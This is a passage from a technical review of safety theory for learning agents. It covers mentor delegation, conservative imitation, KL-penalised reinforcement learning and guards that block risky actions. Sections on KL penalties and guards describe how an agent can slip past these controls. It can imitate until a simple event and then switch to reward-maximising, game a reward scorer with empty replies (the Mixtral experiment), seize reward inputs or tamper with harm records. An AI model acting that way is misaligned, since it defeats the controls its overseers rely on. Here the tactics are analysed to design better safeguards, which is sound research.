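The objection holds for a mentor with a fixed error rate and an agent that never stops asking. But Kosoy's agent plans for a particular γ and delegates on only a small fraction of the steps that matter. Suppose it plans about 100 million steps ahead and, ignoring constants, delegates 100 times. A mentor who makes one fatal error per million requests then has about a 0.01% chance of ruining it. The same mentor would make about 100 fatal choices over that period if it chose every action. The risk can tend to zero as the agent plans further ahead, provided the mentor's error rate falls faster than the number of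 delegations grows.

The rule for delegating would have to change too. If the mentor might take any action with some tiny probability, every action passes the check, so the agent never delegates. An earlier version of delegative learning avoids this by having the agent delegate whenever all its own actions have too high an expected loss. The mentor may err in that version, but errors that cause greater losses must be exponentially less likely.

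This is still a very strong requirement. The exponent has to grow faster than the two-thirds power of the planning horizon, which is about 464 for a horizon of 10,000 steps. With an exponent of 464, the mentor would make a choice that threw away all future value with a probability of at most e⁻⁴⁶⁴, or about 10⁻²⁰¹. No human mentor is that reliable. In principle the mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the theory gives no useful guarantee for a person who slips once in a million requests.

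According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), a short summary of this research, the method can also prevent tampering with the agent's reward or the mentor's advice, under certain assumptions. It likewise keeps the agent from modifying itself in harmful ways. Another variant can stop catastrophes that the mentor could not stop alone. MIRI adds that all these models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

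### Advice for situations that never repeat

In a finite world, an agent with enough time can ask its mentor about every state. Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee for worlds with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. Their MDPs may contain traps, and nobody resets the agent. The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class the agent knows. This policy need not be optimal. When the agent asks, it sees what the mentor would do in the current state. It learns only from these answers, not from rewards.

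The agent also needs local generalization, the assumption that advice about one state remains useful in similar states. Each state is a list of n numbers, so there is a distance between any two. Let S(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, and let πᵐ be the mentor's policy. For some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|S(s, πᵐ(s)) − S(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

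Under this assumption, if s and s′ are close, an agent in s that copies what the mentor would do in s′ is about as likely to avoid catastrophe as if it copied the mentor's choice for s. For example, two X-rays that show spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably call for the same treatment. But if the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption may fail when distance is based on size alone. A better measure would treat the two X-rays as far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to know exactly how far it is from states where it has already asked for help.

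Plaut and colleagues build their agent through three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. They start with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the correct action. For suitable classes of policies, this learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long it runs.

The first reduction saves the mentor's time by having the agent ask only on randomly chosen steps. The learner updates only on those steps. If the learner would make at most 5 mistakes after seeing every answer, it makes at most 50 on average when the agent asks on one step in ten.

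The second reduction makes those 50 mistakes less dangerous. Before the agent follows the learner's prediction, it looks for a state within some distance r where it once asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it takes the action; otherwise, it asks again and does what the mentor says. By local generalization, a mistake then lowers the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × r. If L × r is 0.001, 50 mistakes lower that chance by at most 0.05 in total.

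The model here comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which defines "catastrophe" as any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so the total extra risk, rather than just the average risk, has to tend to zero as the task gets longer.

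The third reduction adds the goal of earning reward without changing the algorithm. An agent can earn less than its mentor because it chooses worse actions in the same states, or because its earlier choices have led it to worse states. Plaut and colleagues showed that an agent whose extra risk is small for every possible definition of catastrophe also visits each state with nearly the same probability as its mentor. Its regret over T steps is then at most T + 1 times the bound on its extra risk. If that bound tends to zero as T grows, the regret per step does too.

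With suitable choices of r and the number of random questions, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is always slower than T, so the agent comes to match its mentor and eventually needs almost no help. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this one compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so it penalises an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided.

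When states have many dimensions, the number of questions grows almost as fast as T. Dividing by T gives T^(−1/(2n+2)) questions per step. This rate falls to one question every ten steps after about 10,000 steps if n = 1, 10²² steps if n = 10 and 10²⁰² steps if n = 100. The rate falls this slowly because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of possible states. In ten dimensions, halving r may require about 1,000 times as many answers.

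The danger of traps does not seem to cause the slow learning. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state worlds where the agent can recover from every error. Starting with a set of examples, or describing states with only a few numbers, could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe the state completely and measure distances perfectly. Measuring distances perfectly would require a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

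### Declining to act

A mentor may be unavailable or responsible for too many systems at once. Liaw and Plaut therefore studied the agent described earlier, which can either do nothing or follow its existing policy ("commit"). The reward for committing has no lower limit, but it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. When the agent does nothing, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

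Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once, and in this setting even one careless trial can have an infinite expected cost. Suppose that committing earns 1 − x on an input at distance x from the familiar one. The first input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Compared with doing nothing, committing loses 1, 3, 7 and so on, so the expected loss is

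1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/8 × 7 + … = 1/2 + 3/4 + 7/8 + …

The terms approach 1, so the sum is infinite. Half the time the loss from the trial is only one point, but the losses on rare distant inputs are so large that the average is infinite. Liaw and Plaut proved that the same can happen whenever the average distance of the inputs is infinite. Committing only with some fixed probability, or waiting a fixed number of rounds first, does not solve the problem.

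Caution can't guarantee low regret either if all T inputs lie at distance T, as the earlier comparison of two worlds showed. Randomising doesn't help. Suppose a fair coin decides between the world where committing earns 1 and the world where it earns 1 − LT. Until the agent first commits, it has no evidence about which one it is in, so its probability q of ever committing is the same in both. Its average regret is therefore at least

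q × (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − q) × T/2

If L = 1 and T = 1,000, this is at least 499.5 for every q, so the agent loses about half a point per round in at least one of the worlds.

If some of the inputs are fairly familiar, the agent can learn from those. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius of ln T, and divides the region into small cells.
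2. If an input lies outside the region, the agent does nothing.
3. If an input lies inside, the agent commits unless its past results in that cell already show that committing is harmful, even after it allows for noise and for differences within the cell.
4. Once it has shown that a cell is harmful, it does nothing there from then on.

Inside the region, the agent assumes that a cell is good until the evidence shows otherwise. The risk is limited because committing earns a positive reward at the centre and the reward can fall only at a limited rate. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. If L = 1, a mistake inside the region loses at most about 14 points, which is bad but tolerable over a million rounds.

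If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the regret grows no faster than about

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × (probability that an input lies outside the region)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The region grows with T, so the probability tends to zero and the regret is sublinear. But the improvement may be very slow. With the distances 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent that plans for a million rounds does nothing on one input in eight. If it plans for a trillion rounds, it still does nothing on one in sixteen.

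The agent has to know L and the amount of noise in its rewards. More importantly, doing nothing has to be safe. A robot vacuum cleaner can stop where it is, but a car that stops steering at motorway speed will crash. The model also contains no permanent traps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that although a loss of T points ruins a run of T rounds, an agent could make up for it over a much longer run.

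### Which mentors deserve trust

The right mentor depends on the disasters people want to avoid. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. The mentor could also be an existing program that people trust to be safe but want to improve on.

Kosoy argues that such mentors are a practical source of knowledge. People who can already do a task know how to avoid its traps, but much of what they know is complicated or intuitive and hard to write down. They can pass it on by demonstrating what to do, without having to describe it formally.

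A mentor can avoid a disaster without being able to recognise it. An engineer might approve the design of a machine that would copy itself uncontrollably, because each part looks harmless, but would almost certainly never build one by accident. If a mentor can reliably recognise dangerous actions as they arise, however, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the mentor block them, because this interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

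A good record shows only that the mentor is safe in the situations the mentor gets into. A driver who has avoided accidents for 30 years by staying at home in icy weather may be no help to an agent that hands over control halfway down an icy hill. Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the mentor is safe in every state. Plaut and colleagues' agent is partly protected because it tends to stay in the kinds of states the mentor would reach. Mentee has no such protection and may hand over control only after its own exploitation has created an emergency.

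The mentor must also know enough to choose safely. In Heaven or Hell, a mentor who identifies the good button only 90% of the time will send the agent to Hell the other 10%. If nobody has better information, no rule for asking can remove that risk.

Using several mentors may improve performance but weaken safety. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that their agent has sublinear regret relative to the best of its mentors. But their safety guarantee for an event no longer holds if even one mentor is reckless. Designers who add an adventurous mentor to improve performance therefore need to trust that mentor as much as the others.

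### The rules compared

| Agent | Setting | Assumption about the mentor | When it asks or declines | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Very large class of history-based environments | Policy is among the mentor-models | Mentor might do much better than the agent's pessimistic value, or that value is 0 | Matches the mentor in the long run; probably never causes a given unprecedented event if β is high enough |
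| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | All computable environments | Policy is among the mentor-models | More often when it expects to learn more | Matches the mentor in the long run; no safety guarantee for its own actions |
| Delegative learner (Kosoy) | Finite MDPs, N hypotheses | Never enters a trap; sometimes takes the best action | Some remaining hypothesis says the mentor would never take the action | Regret against the best policy of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) |
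| Agent using local generalization (Plaut and colleagues) | Infinite-state MDPs without resets | Fixed policy from a known class; advice carries over to nearby states | No similar case supports the action, plus random questions | Regret against the mentor and number of questions both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Golden Handcuffs agent (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Computable environments | One or more trusted mentors | Its best plan has too low a predicted value | Sublinear regret against the best mentor; its own policy never causes a simple enough event before a mentor does |
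| Abstaining agent (Liaw and Plaut) | Independent inputs from a fixed distribution | No mentor; doing nothing is always safe | Input is too unfamiliar, or similar inputs have proved harmful | Sublinear regret |

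## Staying close to a trusted policy and blocking risky actions

Besides asking its mentor for occasional help, an agent can copy the mentor, or it can pursue reward and pay a penalty for behaving differently from the mentor. Designers can also leave the agent's goals alone and let a separate program veto risky actions. All three approaches depend on a learned model of a person or of the world. With the penalty, a better model can make the agent more dangerous rather than safer.

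### Copying a mentor and asking when unsure

An agent that only imitates has no reward to maximise, so it has no reason of its own to take over the keyboard used to enter rewards. It also doesn't need to know how the world works, because it only has to predict what its mentor would do.

However, small errors can build up. A delivery robot that takes one wrong turn may end up on a street where it has never seen its mentor drive, so its next prediction is less reliable. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action 0.1% of the time in situations its mentor gets into. Over 100 steps, a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 for simple copying allows 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not build up.

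Earlier guarantees for imitators also assume that the environment restarts. A driving program satisfies this assumption if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for environments that never restart. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities of its mentor-models, using only the steps at which the mentor acted, and ranks the models from most to least probable.
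2. It keeps every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor to act.

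Suppose the delivery robot has three models of how its mentor handles a new footbridge:

| Mentor-model | Posterior probability | Chance of taking the bridge | Chance of taking the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Careful | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Never crosses | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.1, the robot drops the last model, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. It takes the bridge with probability 0.3, takes the detour with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.3. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three models and never takes the bridge on its own. It takes the detour with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and take the bridge with probability 0.495, even if the real mentor never crosses it.

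### How far events can drift from the mentor's

As long as the mentor's real policy is among the kept models, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the mentor would be to choose it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the real policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, this probability is at least 99%.

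The total probability of an action can still be higher than the mentor's, because the imitator may ask and the mentor may then choose that action. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's probability. These small excesses compound from step to step, so a limit on how far events can drift requires a limit on how often the imitator asks. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

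(A / α³) × (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking tends to 0.

They used this result to bound the probability of any event during the first t steps. If the event's probability tends to zero when the mentor acts alone, it also tends to zero under the imitator, apart from the small chance that the mentor's real policy drops out of the models the imitator keeps. The proof assumes that the mentor's real policy is in the model class, and that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action.

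The bound is extremely loose. Suppose there are two actions, w is 0.5, α is 0.005 and the imitator runs for 1,000 steps. Leaving aside the chance that the real policy drops out, the theorem guarantees that a disaster has less than a 1% chance under the imitator only if its chance under the mentor is below about 1 in 10^199,000. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for things the mentor would never do.

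The imitator did much better than its bounds in a small simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent answers at random, and for each client and question the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible mentor-models. A client quits when the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities.

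With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients made requests at about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of its decisions. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem guarantees only that the sum of θ³ is at most about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would be true even if the imitator asked at every step.

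More computation helps this kind of agent by letting it consider more models of its mentor, which makes it more likely to include the right one. But by design, the imitator can't outperform its mentor. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a coin, a perfect imitator will keep flipping it, whereas the pessimistic agent comes to favour heads.

### Paying a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

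Designers who want an agent to do better than its mentor can let it maximise reward but limit how far its behaviour departs from a trusted "base policy". Companies have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT roughly this way. A language model first learns to predict human text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it, with a penalty for departing from the original predictions.

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent's policy is π and the base policy is ρ, the divergence for a single choice is

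KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The sum is over the actions a, and the divergence is measured in nats. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes once in 1,000 times, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes that action, the divergence is infinite. The divergence over a lifetime is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

An agent with a total budget of 10 nats can therefore make certain something the base policy would do once in 22,026 lifetimes. This lets it outperform its mentor, but the risk of disaster also depends heavily on the size of the budget. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy. A budget of 1 nat keeps its probability below about 6%, while a budget of 10 nats lets it rise to about 52%. A finite budget rules out an event completely only if the event has zero probability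 under the base policy.

Other measures, such as total variation distance, can be worse. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could cause a disaster 1% of the time even if the base policy never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that such an agent takes an action more often than the base policy only if that action maximises its reward, which is dangerous if the reward is flawed.

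The KL penalty has a different weakness because the base policy is normally only an imitation of the people designers trust. Suppose a mentor never presses a certain button, but an imitator presses it 0.5% of the time because the mentor's observed behavior doesn't rule it out. KL(mentor ‖ imitator) is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator is very good by the usual standard. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the mentor, KL(agent ‖ mentor), is infinite.

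### Why an ideal imitator makes the penalty weaker

Cohen and colleagues studied a reward-maximising agent whose base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every computable model of the mentor and gives more weight to shorter programs, as AIXI does with world-models. Because it considers so many models, it remains uncertain about what the mentor would do in a new situation.

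Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Any program that models the mentor can be modified by adding an instruction to maximise reward once E has happened. The original and modified programs make identical predictions before E, so the mentor's record is no evidence for one over the other. Their relative weight therefore depends only on the length of the added instruction. If the instruction takes D bits, the modified program keeps at least 2⁻ᴰ times the original's weight.

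The same applies to every model of the mentor, so once E has happened, the imitator assigns a total probability of at least 2⁻ᴰ to the reward-maximising plan. An agent that follows this plan has a divergence of at most D bits, or 0.693 × D nats, over the rest of its life. If D is 30, the penalty is at most about 21 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per step when spread over a million steps.

For any target value below the best achievable, Cohen and colleagues proved that some policy exceeds the target at a cost of at most

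K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object. U is the agent's goal, v is the target value, p is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through plans. U is very simple for an agent that adds up its rewards. The product v × p is harder to interpret, but a slight adjustment to v can often make the product simple.

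The agent can imitate the base policy, which uses none of its budget, until something simple happens for the first time, and then use the whole budget to switch to the new plan. It doesn't have to cause E. The bound doesn't depend on the mentor's character, so it holds even if the mentor would never behave this way.

The proof uses the same technique as the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, which adds a copy of the world where all reward stops after E. That agent plans for the worst plausible world, so hypotheses it can't rule out make it more careful. With a KL penalty, hypotheses the imitator can't rule out instead allow the agent to act.

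More training data barely helps, because a longer record of the mentor's behaviour still doesn't show what the mentor would do after an event that has never happened. However long the record, there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. For example, an agent that has run for a million steps has yet to reach step ten million, which is almost as easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. However, the next simple event could be far off, and an agent with a short lifetime might not reach it.

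This result is relevant to Cohen and Hutter's claim that caution remains hard even with unlimited computation. A crude imitator might rule out strange behaviour because it has never seen any, whereas an ideal imitator weights every possibility by its simplicity, and a powerful planner can find the possibilities that earn the most reward. Improving either the imitator or the planner can therefore weaken the safeguard. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who need a base policy for a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

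The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within the budget. Whether such a policy is dangerous depends on the reward. If people enter the agent's scores at a keyboard, the plan that earns the most reward may be to take over the keyboard. If the reward measured exactly what people wanted, no penalty would be needed.

### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

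The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing in reply, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation. The agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. They used most of their budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. The agents with 10 nats did the same less reliably.

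GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher who had received less training for reward:

| Comparison | Preferred the first teacher | Preferred the second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Untrained Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 17.7% |

A real teacher would hardly ever respond with repeated silence to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you". Cohen and colleagues doubt that this happens in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agents were more than 10 nats away from human behaviour even when they were within 10 nats of Mixtral.

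Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the total budget halved the average divergence per token. Silences were still about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Most of the divergence comes from the switch, so a longer conversation gives the agent more time to benefit from it. A limit per token may therefore allow much larger departures than developers intend.

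The experiment shows that a reward-maximising agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour while incurring only a small penalty. It does not test the more worrying part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and an experiment with one base model can't show whether the problem grows as imitators improve. The theorem also concerns plans that are simple to describe because they maximise reward, whereas silence, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, is simple for other reasons.

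### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with the conservative one. As long as the mentor's real policy is among the kept models, the conservative imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. The base policy's probability is in the denominator of the KL divergence formula, so lowering it can only increase the penalty. Any agent that stays within its KL budget relative to the conservative imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the real mentor.

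For the robot with α = 0.01, one plausible mentor never crosses the bridge, so crossing carries an infinite penalty. With the ordinary Bayesian imitator, which crosses with probability 0.495, the penalty would be 0.7 nats. They describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The disadvantage is that the robot may have no action with a low penalty. It can still take the detour, but the conservative imitator gives this a probability of only 0.4, so the penalty is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9 nats. A total limit of 10 nats would allow only ten such decisions. In a very unfamiliar situation, every action might have an infinite penalty, so the agent must be able to refuse to act, and ideally a mentor should be available to take over.

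Nobody has tested this proposal on a language model, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the conservative imitator. A group of separately trained models could replace the kept mentor-models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, because if no model in the group accounted for some possibility, the penalty would not account for it either. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people.

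### A guard that looks for a cautious explanation

Another approach is to leave the agent's policy unchanged and add a guard, which estimates the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how such a guard could avoid underestimating the danger when it doesn't know which world-model is true.

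They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If all the theories fit the evidence equally well, a majority vote could easily be wrong. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's. But some theories are far-fetched, so the guard has to weigh how much harm a theory predicts against how plausible it is.

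The simplest case is independent data, where each observation comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on earlier ones. Let w(ν) be the posterior probability of world-model ν and h(ν) the probability of harm that it predicts. The guard finds the world-model ν′ with the largest product w × h and uses h(ν′) as its estimate. If the prior gives the true world μ some probability and all the models make different predictions, the posterior probability of μ tends to 1. At some point, μ becomes more probable than any other model and stays so. From then on,

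w(μ) × h(ν′) ≥ w(ν′) × h(ν′) ≥ w(μ) × h(μ)

The left inequality holds because μ is the most probable model, and the right one holds because ν′ has the largest product. Dividing by w(μ) gives h(ν′) ≥ h(μ), so the guard no longer underestimates the danger.

Suppose a footbridge has a 5% chance of collapsing under a load if it is sound and a 90% chance if it is rotten. The guard multiplies each of these chances by the probability it gives to that condition, then uses the estimate with the larger product. If it gives "sound" a probability of 0.8, the products are 0.04 for "sound" and 0.18 for "rotten", so it uses 90%. The probability-weighted average would be 22%. But if the bridge is rotten and the guard gives "rotten" a probability of only 0.04, the products are 0.048 for "sound" and 0.036 for "rotten", so it wrongly uses 5%. The guarantee applies only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't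 specify how much is enough.

### Data that depend on what the agent does

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on where it has been and what it has done. If two world-models differ only in the effects of an action the agent hasn't tried, their relative probability stays the same, so the true one may never become the most probable.

However, the true world's probability is unlikely to fall very far. By the same martingale argument that protects the pessimistic agent, the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. Dividing the largest product w × h by this minimum gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm, but the limit is often too high to be useful. If "rotten" has a prior probability of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the minimum is 0.005. In the example where the largest product is 0.048, the limit is then 9.6, which rules nothing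 out because a probability is never above 1.

Bengio and colleagues obtained a better bound by having the guard select its world-models with the same rule the conservative imitator uses. The guard then uses the highest estimate of harm among the models it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the true world's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. With α = 0.004, the guard would keep the rotten-bridge model, which has a probability of 0.04, and correctly estimate the danger at 90%.

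This guarantee applies from the start and doesn't require the guard to identify the true world. But the guarantee can fail with probability δ, and designers have to choose α without knowing the true world's prior probability.

The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The models "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" make the same predictions while the record is accurate, so a guard with a small enough α keeps both. If the true model counts tampering as harm, the guard can block the first attempt. But after one undetected failure of the record, the data begin to favour the wrong model.

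### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features, and an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to its average reward. The agent and the guards start with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the list. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps for each setting.

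One guard used the true probabilities, which would not normally be available. When it blocked every action with more than a very small chance of causing an explosion, almost no games ended in one. When it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance, explosions were common, because risk accumulates: 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a total risk of about 93%. Even a perfectly enforced limit on the risk of each action doesn't keep the lifetime risk low unless designers set the limit very low.

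When α was close to 1, the cautious guard kept few hypotheses, blocked little and allowed many explosions. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged its hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem applies only at the very cautious end of this range, because a 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses requires α to be below about 0.00005. At higher values, the guard usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious guard to an averaging one at settings where the agent can still earn a good reward.

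Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems. Simple world-models that wrongly predict harm from a harmless action may fit any amount of data, and nobody has shown how much these models would restrict an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless. Designers also need a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a program can estimate, and a way for the program to reason with partial explanations, since a complete model of the world would be too large to use.

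The remaining problems are computational. A practical guard needs fast ways to approximate the posterior probabilities and to find a cautious hypothesis for each proposed action. An approximate guard will make errors, and an agent searching for rewarding actions may find some whose danger the guard underestimates. More computation would help with these problems, as it does for the conservative imitator.

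### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A later project by some of the same researchers aims to build a predictor that could act as such a guard. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that would learn to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would separate facts from claims, so that "the bridge is safe" would normally appear as "the owner said that the bridge is safe". Training would reward the predictor only for matching the posterior probabilities, never for the effects of its answers.

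The guard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much compared with giving no answer. It averages over hypotheses and relies on a conservative threshold, whereas the 2024 guard looks for the most cautious plausible hypothesis.

The main theorem states that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors would let serious harm past the guard, with probability at most C × R. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

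Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such coordination. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 people only if the guard made 100 errors for each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, so the calculation gives little reassurance about R.

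They also give a simpler result for a predictor with enough computation to match the posterior exactly. Its guard is as safe as the ideal guard, but the result assumes that the ideal guard is safe enough. Many individually acceptable answers could together create a serious risk. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.01, odds of one in a million would rise to about one in 48.

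Bengio and colleagues measure this safety by the posterior probabilities, not by what would actually happen. More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior for a fixed set of data. But if those data contain no sign of a hazard, even the exact posterior may give the hazard too little probability, and the guard will then allow the dangerous action.

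## What the idealised results leave out

No machine could run the pessimistic agent exactly. Designers can make the problem smaller, but finding a cautious policy may still take far too long. The theory also leaves out the damage a real robot can do to its own computer.

### Why small problems are still hard

If an agent knows how its world works, and that world is an MDP with a few hundred states, standard algorithms find the best policy quickly because their running time is polynomial in the number of states. Kosoy has pointed out that when the agent instead has several hypotheses about the world and some of them contain traps, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. For Kosoy, the central question is which approximations to that policy a computer could find in a reasonable time.

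A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve thousands of well-known problems in scheduling, packing and routing. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any of these, and the known exact methods can take exponential time. If each extra hypothesis doubled the work, 60 hypotheses would take about 10¹⁵ times as long as 10.

Planning is difficult because the agent must account for everything it might learn. In a known MDP, the best action depends only on the current state. With several hypotheses, it also depends on the agent's beliefs, which change with what the agent observes. If each step can produce two different observations, there are about 10¹⁵ possible records after 50 steps. Without traps, an agent can avoid most of this planning. Thompson sampling, for instance, plans for one hypothesis at a time and corrects its mistakes later, which the agent can't do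 after falling into a trap.

Some priors with traps are learnable because the agent has a safe test, such as crossing the footbridge unloaded. Designers might want to check for such tests before they switch the agent on, but according to Kosoy, that check is also NP-hard.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They call a policy safe if an agent recalled at a random time would get home with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The agent must also have a single plan for getting home. If it enters a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, a way home certainly exists. But that is little use to an agent that doesn't know which exit to take.

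Moldovan and Abbeel replace the hard calculation with an easier one that never overestimates safety. It merges the agent's hypotheses into one average world and subtracts a penalty where the hypotheses differ. If a step leads home in worlds with a total probability of 95% and into a pit in the others, the agent's chance of getting home is 95%, but the easier calculation subtracts 9.5 percentage points and gives 85.5%. An agent that requires 90% will refuse this step even though it meets the requirement. The agent therefore explores less than it could, but it keeps its safety guarantee. The method worked on simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

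Planning for the worst of several worlds is at least as difficult. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that finding the best worst-case policy for a finite list of MDPs is PSPACE-complete, even over a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes every problem in NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that the problem is still PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of the current state.

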